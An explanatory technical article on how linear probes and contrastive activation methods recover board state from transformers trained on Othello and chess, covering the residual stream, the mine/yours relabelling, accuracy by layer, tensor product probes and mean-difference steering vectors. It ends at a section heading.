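# Linear probes and contrastive activation methods for recovering world state from transformers

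## What is world state, and where in a transformer would one look for it?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Large language models are transformers, and so are the much smaller networks that researchers train on a single board game for study. These networks are trained only on sequences, but the sequences describe situations. For example, a list of chess moves describes a game, and after each move every piece still in play stands on a particular square. World state means the facts about the situation that the input describes. Researchers disagree about how far transformers track world state and how far they rely on statistical regularities in the sequence. Settling the question for a given network requires looking inside it.

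Researchers often use two methods to look for world state. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a labelled fact from the network's activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. A mean difference, the usual contrastive method, is the average activation over one group of inputs minus the average over another. Each method produces a vector that is supposed to represent a fact, and the two vectors often differ.

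### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, the units into which its input divides. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one. In the Othello models below it is a whole move, and in the chess models it is a single character. The network first turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in all the game models discussed here, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it. In notation close to that of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, with $x_t^l$ for the vector at position $t$ on entering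 layer $l$:

$$x_t^{l,\text{mid}} = x_t^l + \sum_h \text{Att}_h^l(x_{\le t}^l), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_t^{l,\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

The running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, both through linear maps. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. The linearity also means that no coordinate is special. If the whole 512-dimensional space were rotated, together with every matrix that touches it, the network would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the colour of one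 square to sit in, say, coordinate 217, so people look for directions instead of coordinates.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A network with 8 layers that has read 30 moves has 8 × 30 activations, not counting the initial embeddings. The natural place to look for the board after move 30 is position 30, because attention runs only backwards and that position has access to all 30 moves and nothing later. The right layer is harder to predict. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as the game has moves, which for Othello is 60, to update the board recursively, one move at a time, as a person would. An eight-layer network has to compute the board in some other, much shallower way, so researchers try every layer.

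### What it means for a fact to lie along a direction

Suppose an activation has the form $x = r + c\,d$, where $d$ is a unit vector, $c$ is a number that is high when the disc on a certain square is black and low when it is white, and $r$ is the rest of the activation, perpendicular to $d$. The dot product $x \cdot d$ equals $c$, so anyone who knows $d$ can read the colour of the disc. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation raises $c$ by $\alpha$ and does not change $r$. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs in order to change its output.

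This arithmetic is exact only if the directions for different facts are perpendicular, and often they cannot be. A chess square can be empty or hold any of twelve pieces, so it has 13 possible states, and 64 squares give 832 combinations of square and state. If each combination had its own direction, 832 directions would have to fit in 512 dimensions. Some would have to overlap, so reading one fact would pick up a little of another, and steering one would disturb another.

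A network need not represent every fact as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models arranging the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute and therefore uninformative. The survey concludes that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. Whether a game model represents the board linearly is therefore a question for experiment.

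### Why board games, and how Othello works

For most text, nobody can write down the full world state, so researchers cannot check a model's internal record against it. Games do not have this problem. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for position tracking, states that chess move sequences "induce an exactly defined latent board state". A short program can replay any number of games and label every square after each move.

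Othello is the simpler of the two games. Black and white play on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs on the central squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. All the opposing discs in between flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move misses the turn, and the game ends when neither side can move.

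For example, black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. Black opens at E3, which traps the white disc on E4 against the black one on E5 and turns it black. White can now reply at D3, F3 or F5. F3 turns E4 white again, because E4 lies diagonally between F3 and the white disc on D5. The other two replies leave E4 black. After E3 and F3, E4 has flipped twice, although it does not appear in the move list.

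This is why the board is not a linear function of the moves. A linear function would have to assign each move a fixed contribution to the colour of E4 and add the contributions up. But F3's effect on E4 depends on who holds the far end of the diagonal at that moment, which depends on earlier flips. Whether a square is occupied, however, is linear in the input, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent World Representations*, because a square is occupied if its token appears anywhere in the list (the central four always are). In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a classifier that simulated no flips and had only the record of who last placed a disc where, and how long ago. It gave the right state for about 80% of squares overall but only about 65% of occupied ones, leaving the rest for a network to compute.

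The rules also let us score a board edit, an intervention on activations meant to make the model treat one or more squares as different from the true position. In the position after E3, white may play D3, F3 or F5. If E4 is edited from black to white, the legal moves become C4, D3, E2, E6 and F5. A successful edit should therefore remove F3 from the model's predictions and add C4, E2 and E6, even though the list of moves in the input has not changed. Li and colleagues take the model's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and count the false positives and false negatives. Legal play cannot produce the edited position in this example, or half of their 2,000 test cases, which makes it harder to explain a success by memory of the training games.

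### Othello-GPT and the chess models

Most of this research builds on Othello-GPT, a model made by Li and colleagues. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play, without giving it the board or the rules. Random play has no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction spreads its probability over the legal moves.

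The trained model's top prediction is illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues retrained the model without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree, the error rate on test games was still only 0.02%. Garg retested the released model on 1,000 new games and found that its top prediction was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. The model does give some probability to illegal moves below its top prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability across all illegal moves grows as the game goes on, to about 7% near the end.

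Li and colleagues also trained a version on roughly 140,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal far more often, 5.17% of the time. This left it unclear whether a transformer tracks the board only when trained on millions of artificial games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small and turned to chess, where human games are plentiful. He trained two models on 16 million games from the public Lichess database. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and both have a 512-dimensional residual stream.

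The input here is closer to ordinary text. Each game is a string in standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models read up to 1,023 characters, one at a time, from a vocabulary of 32. The string doesn't state the full position. For example, "Nf3" gives the square where the knight lands but not the one it came from. The 8-layer model's moves are legal 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer model's 99.8%. Against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, roughly a 1,300-rated player, the 8-layer model won 46% of its games and the 16-layer model won 64%. In a sample of 100 of the models' games, every one differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

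Human games, unlike random ones, also have hidden variables besides the board, such as the players' strength. This matters for comparing methods because Karvonen used a mean difference to find a direction for that variable.

### Decodable, steerable, used

Researchers might make several different claims about a direction for "white disc on E4", and they have not always distinguished these claims in the literature.

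The weakest claim is that the fact is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations on inputs outside the probe's training set. The kind of probe must be stated because the result can depend on it, as well as on how the fact is worded. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* found the linear structure only with mine/yours labels, which describe each piece relative to the player to move rather than by colour.

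Decoding information from an activation doesn't show whether or how the rest of the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates this with an activation split into two parts, where the first contains a perfect model of the world and all later layers take their input from the second. A probe on the whole activation would succeed, but the world model would have no influence on the network's output. The paper also requires a world model to be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function of the input already yields it. Occupied squares in Othello fail this condition, for the reason given above, but the colours of the pieces meet it.

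A stronger claim is that the fact is steerable, meaning that adding the direction changes the output as a change in the fact should. Some studies have found one property without the other. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a robot arm and found that a linear probe could predict how much of a task remained, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. When they added the probe's direction to simulate progress, the robot's actions did not move towards those of a later stage. The added signal also did not appear in probe readings at any later layer, so the result may reflect that particular direction more than whether progress affects the model's actions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of task and language model and reports 10 cases where steering worked but decoding did not, against 3 of the reverse.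 It decoded with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to intermediate activations. A trained probe is less restricted and might have found something in those ten cases.

The strongest claim is that the model ordinarily uses the direction, meaning that the fact affects the output through that part of the activations when nobody intervenes. Successful steering is not quite enough to show this, although Bhardwaj and colleagues and many other papers treat it as the test. Adding a vector can create an activation that no real input produces, and the output may then change through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Patching, which replaces an activation with one from another real input, partly avoids this problem. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching to study image models that count objects. In the final layer, the tokens for the objects held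 an easily decodable count that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria from philosophy, due to Harding. Under these criteria, an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activation could in principle misrepresent the property. In a board game, the last condition suggests an experiment that can be done without editing the activations. If an Othello model's activations wrongly represent E4 as holding a white disc after the opening at E3, and the model uses them, then C4 should be among its predicted replies.

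## How does a linear probe read a board, and how accurately?

### Training a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the trained model on a set of games and stores the activations at one layer, a vector of 512 numbers for each move. A program replays the same games and records the true state of every square after every move, so each stored activation gets 64 labels. The researcher fits one classifier per square to predict that square's label from the activation, and tests the classifiers on games outside the training set.

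For square $s$ and activation $x$, the classifier is

$$p_s(x) = \text{softmax}(W_s x)$$

In Othello a square has three possible states, so $W_s$ holds three rows of 512 weights. Each row's dot product with the activation is the score for one state. Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing by the total. Scores of 4, 1 and −2, for example, become 95%, 5% and 0.2%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true state, averaged over the training positions. The 64 classifiers for one layer have 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights in total.

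Adding the same number to all three scores for a square leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the probe's rows matter, and two directions per square are enough to capture them. Nanda computes one direction that separates the two players' discs (the row for one minus the row for the other) and another that separates empty squares from occupied ones (the row for empty minus half of each of the other two). For all 64 squares, this gives 128 directions, a quarter of the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

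The amount of data varies between studies, with little effect. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games, but their probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. They tested on 1,000 new games. Li and colleagues split their positions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for validation, so positions from the same game could appear in both sets. In his earlier experiments, Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, partly because the activation at the first move has about 20 times the norm of any other.

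Accuracy here means the share of squares the probe gets right across all test positions. The same result looks worse when errors are counted per board. A probe with 99.6% accuracy gets about one square wrong in every four boards, and one with 75% accuracy gets an average of 16 squares wrong per board.

### The first result, with squares labelled by colour

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Their linear probes did badly, with an error rate that was lowest after layer 3, at 20.4%, and rose to 23.1% by layer 8. Probes on an untrained copy of the network had error rates of 27% to 29%, so training the network improved the linear readout by only a few percentage points.

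They then tried a slightly more powerful probe with one hidden layer,

$$p_s(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The error fell to 11.3% after layer 1 and to 1.7% after layer 7. On the untrained network the same probe still had errors of about 26%. Li and colleagues repeated everything with 100 random seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between the two kinds of probe. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

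Later work reproduced the poor linear result and put it somewhat lower, at about 75% accuracy. After move $t$ an Othello board holds $4 + t$ discs, so over a whole game about 53% of squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73%. This suggests that the linear probes were reading which squares were occupied and almost nothing about colour. Garg confirmed this with a more careful test. Adding the activations to a record of who placed a disc where, with no flips, did not improve a linear prediction of black, white or empty (the change was −0.1 points). When Garg relabelled the squares by player, adding the activations improved the prediction by 18 points.

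### Relabelling by player

Nanda arrived at the relabelling while looking at single neurons, after noticing that some fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 with a black disc on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the opposite colours when it was even. He trained one linear probe on odd moves only and another on even moves only. Both were nearly perfect, and the directions they learned for the same square were close to negatives of each other.

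The model represents "disc on E4 belonging to the player who moves next" along a fixed direction, rather than "black disc on E4". Nanda and colleagues used the same released model as Li and colleagues, and trained a single linear probe on all moves to classify each square as mine, yours or empty. The probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $\tau$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let $m$ be +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

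$$c = \tau m$$

All four combinations turn up on E4 within three moves of the opening that the previous section used:

| Moves so far | To move ($\tau$) | Disc on E4 ($m$) | Colour of E4 ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | white (−1) | yours (−1) | black (+1) |
| E3, D3 | black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
| E3, F3 | black (+1) | yours (−1) | white (−1) |
| E3, F3, G3 | white (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |

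Suppose the activation carries $\tau$ along one direction and $m$ along another. Any linear readout of the two has the form $a\tau + bm + k$, with constants $a$, $b$ and $k$. To give the colour, it must be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. Adding its values in the first two rows cancels the $\tau$ and $m$ terms and leaves $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. Adding its values in the last two also leaves $2k$, so $k$ must be negative. No choice of constants satisfies both conditions. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the standard example of a function that a linear classifier cannot compute.

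A linear cutoff could still get three of the four rows right, but probe training does not find one because it minimises cross-entropy, not the number of mistakes. When the four combinations are equally common, cross-entropy is lowest at $a = b = k = 0$, where the probe gives each colour a probability of one half. In real games the combinations are not quite equally common, because the player who has just moved has also just flipped discs and so tends to hold more of them. This probably explains part of the small margin above 73%.

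The argument also assumes that whose turn it is can be read from the activations. Baldwin (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, using a model of the same design trained on 5 million games. A linear probe for the next player was right more than 99% of the time. Its "black to play" and "white to play" directions were almost exact opposites, as expected for a single quantity that switches between +1 and −1. A linear probe can therefore read both factors, even though it cannot read their product.

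It also becomes clear how the nonlinear probe could succeed. Since $\tau + m$ is ±2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ,

$$c = \text{ReLU}(\tau + m) + \text{ReLU}(-\tau - m) - 1$$

and two hidden units per square are enough to turn the model's two linear facts into a colour. Nanda suspected that the probe of Li and colleagues had learned something of this kind. If so, the nonlinearity that they found was in their probe, which computed the colour from two facts that the model stores linearly.

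Converting colours to mine and yours gives researchers little freedom to make the board look linear through their choice of labels. The conversion takes one bit per position, the same bit for all 64 squares, and for most positions that bit follows from the length of the move list. It contains no information about which discs have flipped. The change takes one line of code. *othello gpt 0* (2025), an account of a replication on a smaller board, stores black as +1, white as −1 and empty as 0, and multiplies every second board by −1.

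Baldwin points out that defining mine and yours by odd and even moves is slightly wrong for full games, because a player with no legal move has to pass and the other player then moves twice. Passes happen mostly near the end. Nanda and colleagues, who use this definition, find that their probes become less accurate late in the game. They suggest that the model may not need the exact board by then, or may not be able to compute it reliably. Wrong labels after a pass could also be part of the explanation.

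The relative labels also suit the game because its rules treat the two colours alike, so a single rule about "my discs" and "your discs" covers every move, instead of separate versions for black and white. Nanda and colleagues found that some of the model's attention heads use the same distinction, attending only to the moves of the player about to play or only to the opponent's. A head can pick out one player's moves without information about who is black, because every second move, counting back from the current position, belongs to the same player.

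Nanda and colleagues argue that whether a representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the researcher probes for. If a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, it might contain a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. A researcher probing for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but one probing for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law, would call it linear. A failed linear probe may therefore only mean that the researcher probed for a different quantity from the one the network represents.

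### Accuracy by layer

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer Othello model and compared both sets of labels at every layer. With colour labels, accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 75.8%. With mine/yours labels, their figures match those of Nanda and colleagues to within 0.1 points if Nanda and colleagues' columns, numbered 0 to 7, are read as layers 1 to 8. The table below reads them that way. Column 0 should mean the token vectors before any layer has acted on them, but that can hardly be right for the mine/yours results. Nanda and colleagues also report that those initial vectors distinguish empty from occupied squares only 76.8% of the time, which is too low for the three-way accuracy of 90.9% given in column 0.

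| Accuracy (%) after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, colour labels (Li and colleagues) | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Nonlinear, colour labels (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, mine/yours labels (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
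| Linear, mine/yours labels (Nanda and colleagues) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

With the right labels, the linear probe is more accurate than the nonlinear one at every layer, even though it is simpler. If the model stored the board nonlinearly, we would expect the nonlinear probe to be more accurate.

The mine/yours rows also show the board taking shape gradually. Information about empty squares arrives almost at once. After the attention heads of the first layer, and before that layer's MLP, the probe of Nanda and colleagues separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Most of the later improvement must therefore come from working out who owns each disc. The same kind of probe can also read which discs the latest move has flipped. Its F1 score rises from about 75 to 97 out of 100 over the first six columns of their results. (F1 combines the share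 of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe finds. It is more informative than accuracy here because most squares do not flip on a given move.)

The probes' directions change little across layers, even as accuracy rises. Nanda trained his probe after layer 6 and found that it also worked well after layer 4. Baldwin applied the probes trained at each layer to activations from layer 6, where they did better than on their own layers. The differences between layers' directions looked to him more like random noise than structure. So the later layers seem to strengthen a signal that already lies along roughly the right directions.

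A linear probe can read the board well even in a shallow model. Hazineh and colleagues trained models with one to eight layers and found that the probe after layer 1 was about equally accurate in models with one, four and eight layers. The smallest model, with a single attention head, still chose legal moves about 95% of the time, though editing experiments are needed to test whether such a shallow model uses the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) tested probes under different rules, using models trained on one or more variants of Othello. Mine/yours probes could read the board for every variant, but less accurately in models trained on several variants than in those trained on one.

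Researchers now mostly read the board from the middle or late layers. For example, Cao and colleagues use the activations after layer 5 to study the model's illegal moves.

### Chess

The formula is the same for chess, but the matrices are larger because there are more kinds of piece. A square has 13 possible states, so its matrix is 512 × 13, and 64 squares need 425,984 weights per layer. The input is also less convenient because the models read single characters, so each move takes up several positions and a researcher must choose one to read. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, use the character just before White's move, which in this notation is the full stop after the move number.

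The product problem also arises in chess, since a white pawn is "my pawn" on White's turn and "your pawn" on Black's. To avoid it, Karvonen trains two groups of 64 probes at each layer, one on positions where White moves and one on positions where Black moves. Within each group $\tau$ is constant, so colour determines ownership and a linear probe can learn either. Pooling all the positions and relabelling the pieces as mine or yours would also solve the problem, with half as many weights. Nanda also trained his first Othello probes separately on odd and even moves, and later wrote that relabelling would have been cleaner.

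Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that the models had not seen and tested them on another 10,000. The best results per square were:

| Model | Trained (%) | Untrained (%) | Most accurate around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1 | 75.0 | layer 6 |
| 16 layers | 99.6 | 74.7 | layer 12 |

The untrained figures are high partly because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, and a probe that recognises empty squares gets most of its score from them. The F1 scores for individual pieces are a better guide. On the untrained models they are about 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces and reach 0.82 for empty squares. On the trained models every piece scores at least 0.97, including the kings and queens, which occupy few squares. Karvonen and colleagues exclude empty squares when they score whole boards, and report an F1 of 0.98 for linear probes on chess and 0.99 on Othello.

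The 16-layer model reaches an accuracy comparable to the smaller model's only at about layer 12. This is later than one might expect, since computing the position early would leave more layers for choosing a move. The larger model uses twice as many layers to compute the position and ends up with a slightly more accurate representation of it.

Karvonen's probes also show that a model trained on enough human games can learn a board representation that probes can read. By contrast, even nonlinear probes had an error rate of at least 9.4% on the Othello model trained on championship games.

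Karvonen also used a linear probe to estimate the strength of the player with the white pieces, which the rules of chess do not determine. He first trained the probe to predict the player's Elo rating between turns 25 and 35. It was off by 150 points on average, against 215 for a probe on an untrained model. Most players in the data have ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor predictor cannot be off by much. He therefore switched to the easier task of classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 88.6% on the 8-layer one, against about 70% on untrained models. This is much less reliable than the readout of the board. Players of different strength can make the same moves, so the moves so far may not be enough to tell how strong a player is. Accuracy for strength was highest in the last layer, while accuracy for the board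 peaked earlier. Karvonen suggests that the model estimates strength in parallel with the position and uses the estimate near the end of the network to select a move.

### Do the directions share any structure?

An ordinary Othello probe learns 192 rows of weights, one for each combination of square and state. Its design doesn't relate the rows to one another, even though some share a square, such as "mine on E4" and "yours on E4", and others share a state, such as "mine on E4" and "mine on D3". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tests whether the rows can be built from a smaller set of reusable parts.

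They used a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in vectors. Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$, and each state $c$ (mine, yours or empty) has a vector $f_c$. The matrix $r_s f_c^\top$, which contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other, records that square $s$ is in state $c$. Adding up one such matrix for each square gives a binding matrix that describes the whole board:

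$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^\top$$

where $y(s)$ is the true state of square $s$. To read a square back, one computes a score for each state,

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

If the square vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the terms for the other squares in this sum are zero, leaving only $f_{y(s)} \cdot f_c$. With suitable state vectors, this dot product is largest when $c$ is the true state.

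The tensor product probe learns the square vectors, the state vectors and a linear map $M$ that turns an activation into $B$. Its scores are linear in the activation, so it cannot decode anything an ordinary linear probe could not. Unlike in an ordinary probe, the 192 effective directions must all come from 64 square vectors and three state vectors.

Lee and colleagues found that 52-dimensional square vectors and two-dimensional state vectors were enough for 99% accuracy after layer 7, the same as their ordinary linear probes. One-dimensional state vectors were not enough. One axis of the state vectors separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates mine from yours, the same two contrasts that Nanda had constructed by hand.

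This tensor product probe has 56,582 parameters, about 57.5% of the 98,304 in an ordinary probe. This comparison overstates the saving, because softmax makes one of the ordinary probe's three directions for each square redundant. Leaving out that direction reduces the ordinary probe to 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 weights without any shared structure, and the tensor product probe has only about 14% fewer. Lee and colleagues show that with 64-dimensional square vectors, the tensor product probe merely rewrites the ordinary one, because every square can have its own dimension. Only the compressed versions, in which the 64 squares have to share fewer dimensions, test whether the structure is there.

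Lee and colleagues also considered whether any compression method would have worked as well. Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to approximate a matrix with fewer numbers, keeps only the $k$ directions that account for most of it. When applied to the ordinary probe's weights, it matches the size of the tensor product probe at $k = 80$, but its accuracy is only 85%. It reaches 99% at $k = 120$, with about 50% more parameters. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tensor product probe has found structure beyond low rank. The evidence supports this conclusion but is weaker than it appears, because SVD approximates the finished weights without regard to which errors change a prediction, whereas the tensor product probe was trained to classify squares. The tensor product probe also has 104 dimensions (52 × 2), while the SVD of equal size has 80. A probe restricted to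 80 dimensions from the start of training would be a fairer comparison, and would probably score above 85%.

The probe was given no information about which squares are adjacent, but about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belong to squares that touch it on the board. This pattern could come from the game rather than the model, since adjacent squares often hold the same player's discs. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, which used boards from real games but gave each combination of square and state a random vector. They measured how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, predicts the similarity of their vectors. Distance explained 54% of the variance for Othello-GPT and 24% for the artificial activations. When the probe was trained on boards with colours drawn at random, the figure was 3%. So the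 statistics of the game account for some of the geometry, and the model's activations appear to contribute the rest. Baldwin saw a similar pattern in ordinary linear probes, whose directions overlap more for adjacent squares than for distant ones, but could not tell whether the overlap came from the model or from the probe's training.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or that it keeps squares and states in separate parts of its activations, and they did not study how the factors relate to the model's own mechanism. The factors are not unique, because a matching change to $M$ can cancel a change to the square vectors and leave every score the same. A researcher also has to know that the world consists of squares and states before training such a probe.

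## How do contrastive activation methods find a direction?

Most contrastive methods find a direction by subtracting activations, without training a classifier. They differ in how many inputs they use and in how they combine the differences.

### From one pair to many

The simplest version, activation addition, uses two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, run a language model on "Love" and on "Hate" and record its activations on entering layer $l$. The steering vector is

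$$h_A^l = h_+^l - h_-^l$$

They pad the shorter prompt so that both prompts have the same number of tokens, which gives one difference in activations for each token position. When the model reads a new prompt, they multiply these differences by a chosen number, the injection coefficient, and add them to the activations at layer $l$. In GPT-2-XL, which has a 1,600-dimensional residual stream, they subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". Adding the result at the best layer made the model write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

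A single pair cannot separate the property of interest from everything else that differs between the two inputs. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for "my disc on E4" in Othello, and subtracts the activation after E3 and F3 from the activation after E3 and D3. Both games are two moves long and black is to move in both, yet the boards differ on four squares:

| Square | After E3, D3 | After E3, F3 |
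|---|---|---|
| E4 | mine | yours |
| D4 | yours | mine |
| D3 | yours | empty |
| F3 | empty | yours |

The difference vector mixes all four changes.

Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs instead. With $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the two activations in pair $i$, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the averages of the two groups,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^+ - x_i^-\right) = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

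Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used this method on Meta's Llama 2 chat models for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. Each pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. They take the activation at the letter. The text before it is identical, so the subject of the question cancels when they subtract one activation from the other. The difference between the letters remains, and the researchers could always separate the activations into an A cluster and a B cluster, even at layers where the behaviour made no visible difference. The vector would largely mean "A rather than B" if A always marked the behaviour, but the letters cancel in the average if A marks it in half of the questions.

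The second equality in the formula means that $v$ stays the same if the positive inputs are paired with different negative ones. Pairs are still useful because they make the two groups alike in everything except the property. Averaging shrinks the differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but it can't remove a difference that regularly accompanies the property, however many pairs there are.

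Researchers can check a mean difference by testing whether the individual differences point the same way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviours and found that steering was more reliable where the differences agreed more closely with their average. Vectors built for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so a behaviour's contrastive direction depends on the prompts used to compute it.

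### The first principal component

*Representation Engineering* (2023) instead combines the differences using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For a process such as honesty, the method pairs prompts that call for it with reference prompts, flips the sign of every second difference in activations, and takes the first principal component as its "reading vector". Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough.

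The sign flips matter because PCA normally starts by subtracting the average. Write each difference as $v + \varepsilon_i$, where $v$ is the mean difference and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to pair $i$, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Subtracting the average would remove $v$, the very thing the researcher is looking for. With alternating signs the average is close to zero, and the covariance of the flipped differences is

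$$vv^\top + \Sigma$$

The first principal component lies close to $v$ when $v$ is long compared with the variation in $\Sigma$. When the pairs vary more strongly in some other respect, the component can align with that variation instead. A mean difference avoids this problem because $\Sigma$ affects it only through sampling noise.

For concepts, *Representation Engineering* also applies PCA to differences between arbitrary inputs, without labels. The covariance of these differences is twice that of the activations, so PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most. This direction can represent a concept if the researcher writes the prompts around it. But in a set of Othello games, 64 squares vary at once, along with the move number and the side to move, so there is no reason to expect the direction to represent one particular square.

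### From a direction to a reader

To read a fact with a contrastive direction, a researcher takes the dot product $v \cdot x$ and compares it with a threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which looks for a truth signal in medical question answering, sets the threshold halfway between the projections of the two group means. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps the direction fixed and uses logistic regression to fit only the threshold. The same procedure works for a principal component, but PCA doesn't determine the component's sign, so the researcher has to determine which end means "yes".

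The midpoint rule is equivalent to assigning each activation to the nearer group mean. An activation is closer to $\mu^+$ than to $\mu^-$ when $\lVert x-\mu^+\rVert^2 < \lVert x-\mu^-\rVert^2$. Expanding both sides and cancelling $\lVert x\rVert^2$ gives

$$(\mu^+ - \mu^-)\cdot x \;>\; (\mu^+ - \mu^-)\cdot\frac{\mu^+ + \mu^-}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the projection of the midpoint. With three states per square, the nearest of the three means has the highest score

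$$\mu_c \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_c\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is mine, yours or empty. This is linear in the activation, like the probe in the previous section, with a constant added for each state. The reader therefore cannot pick up anything that is out of reach for a linear probe with such constants. Only the source of the weights differs. A probe's weights come from repeated corrections to its predictions, while these come straight from averages. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which applied the method to true and false statements, calls it mass-mean probing.

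### The cheese vector

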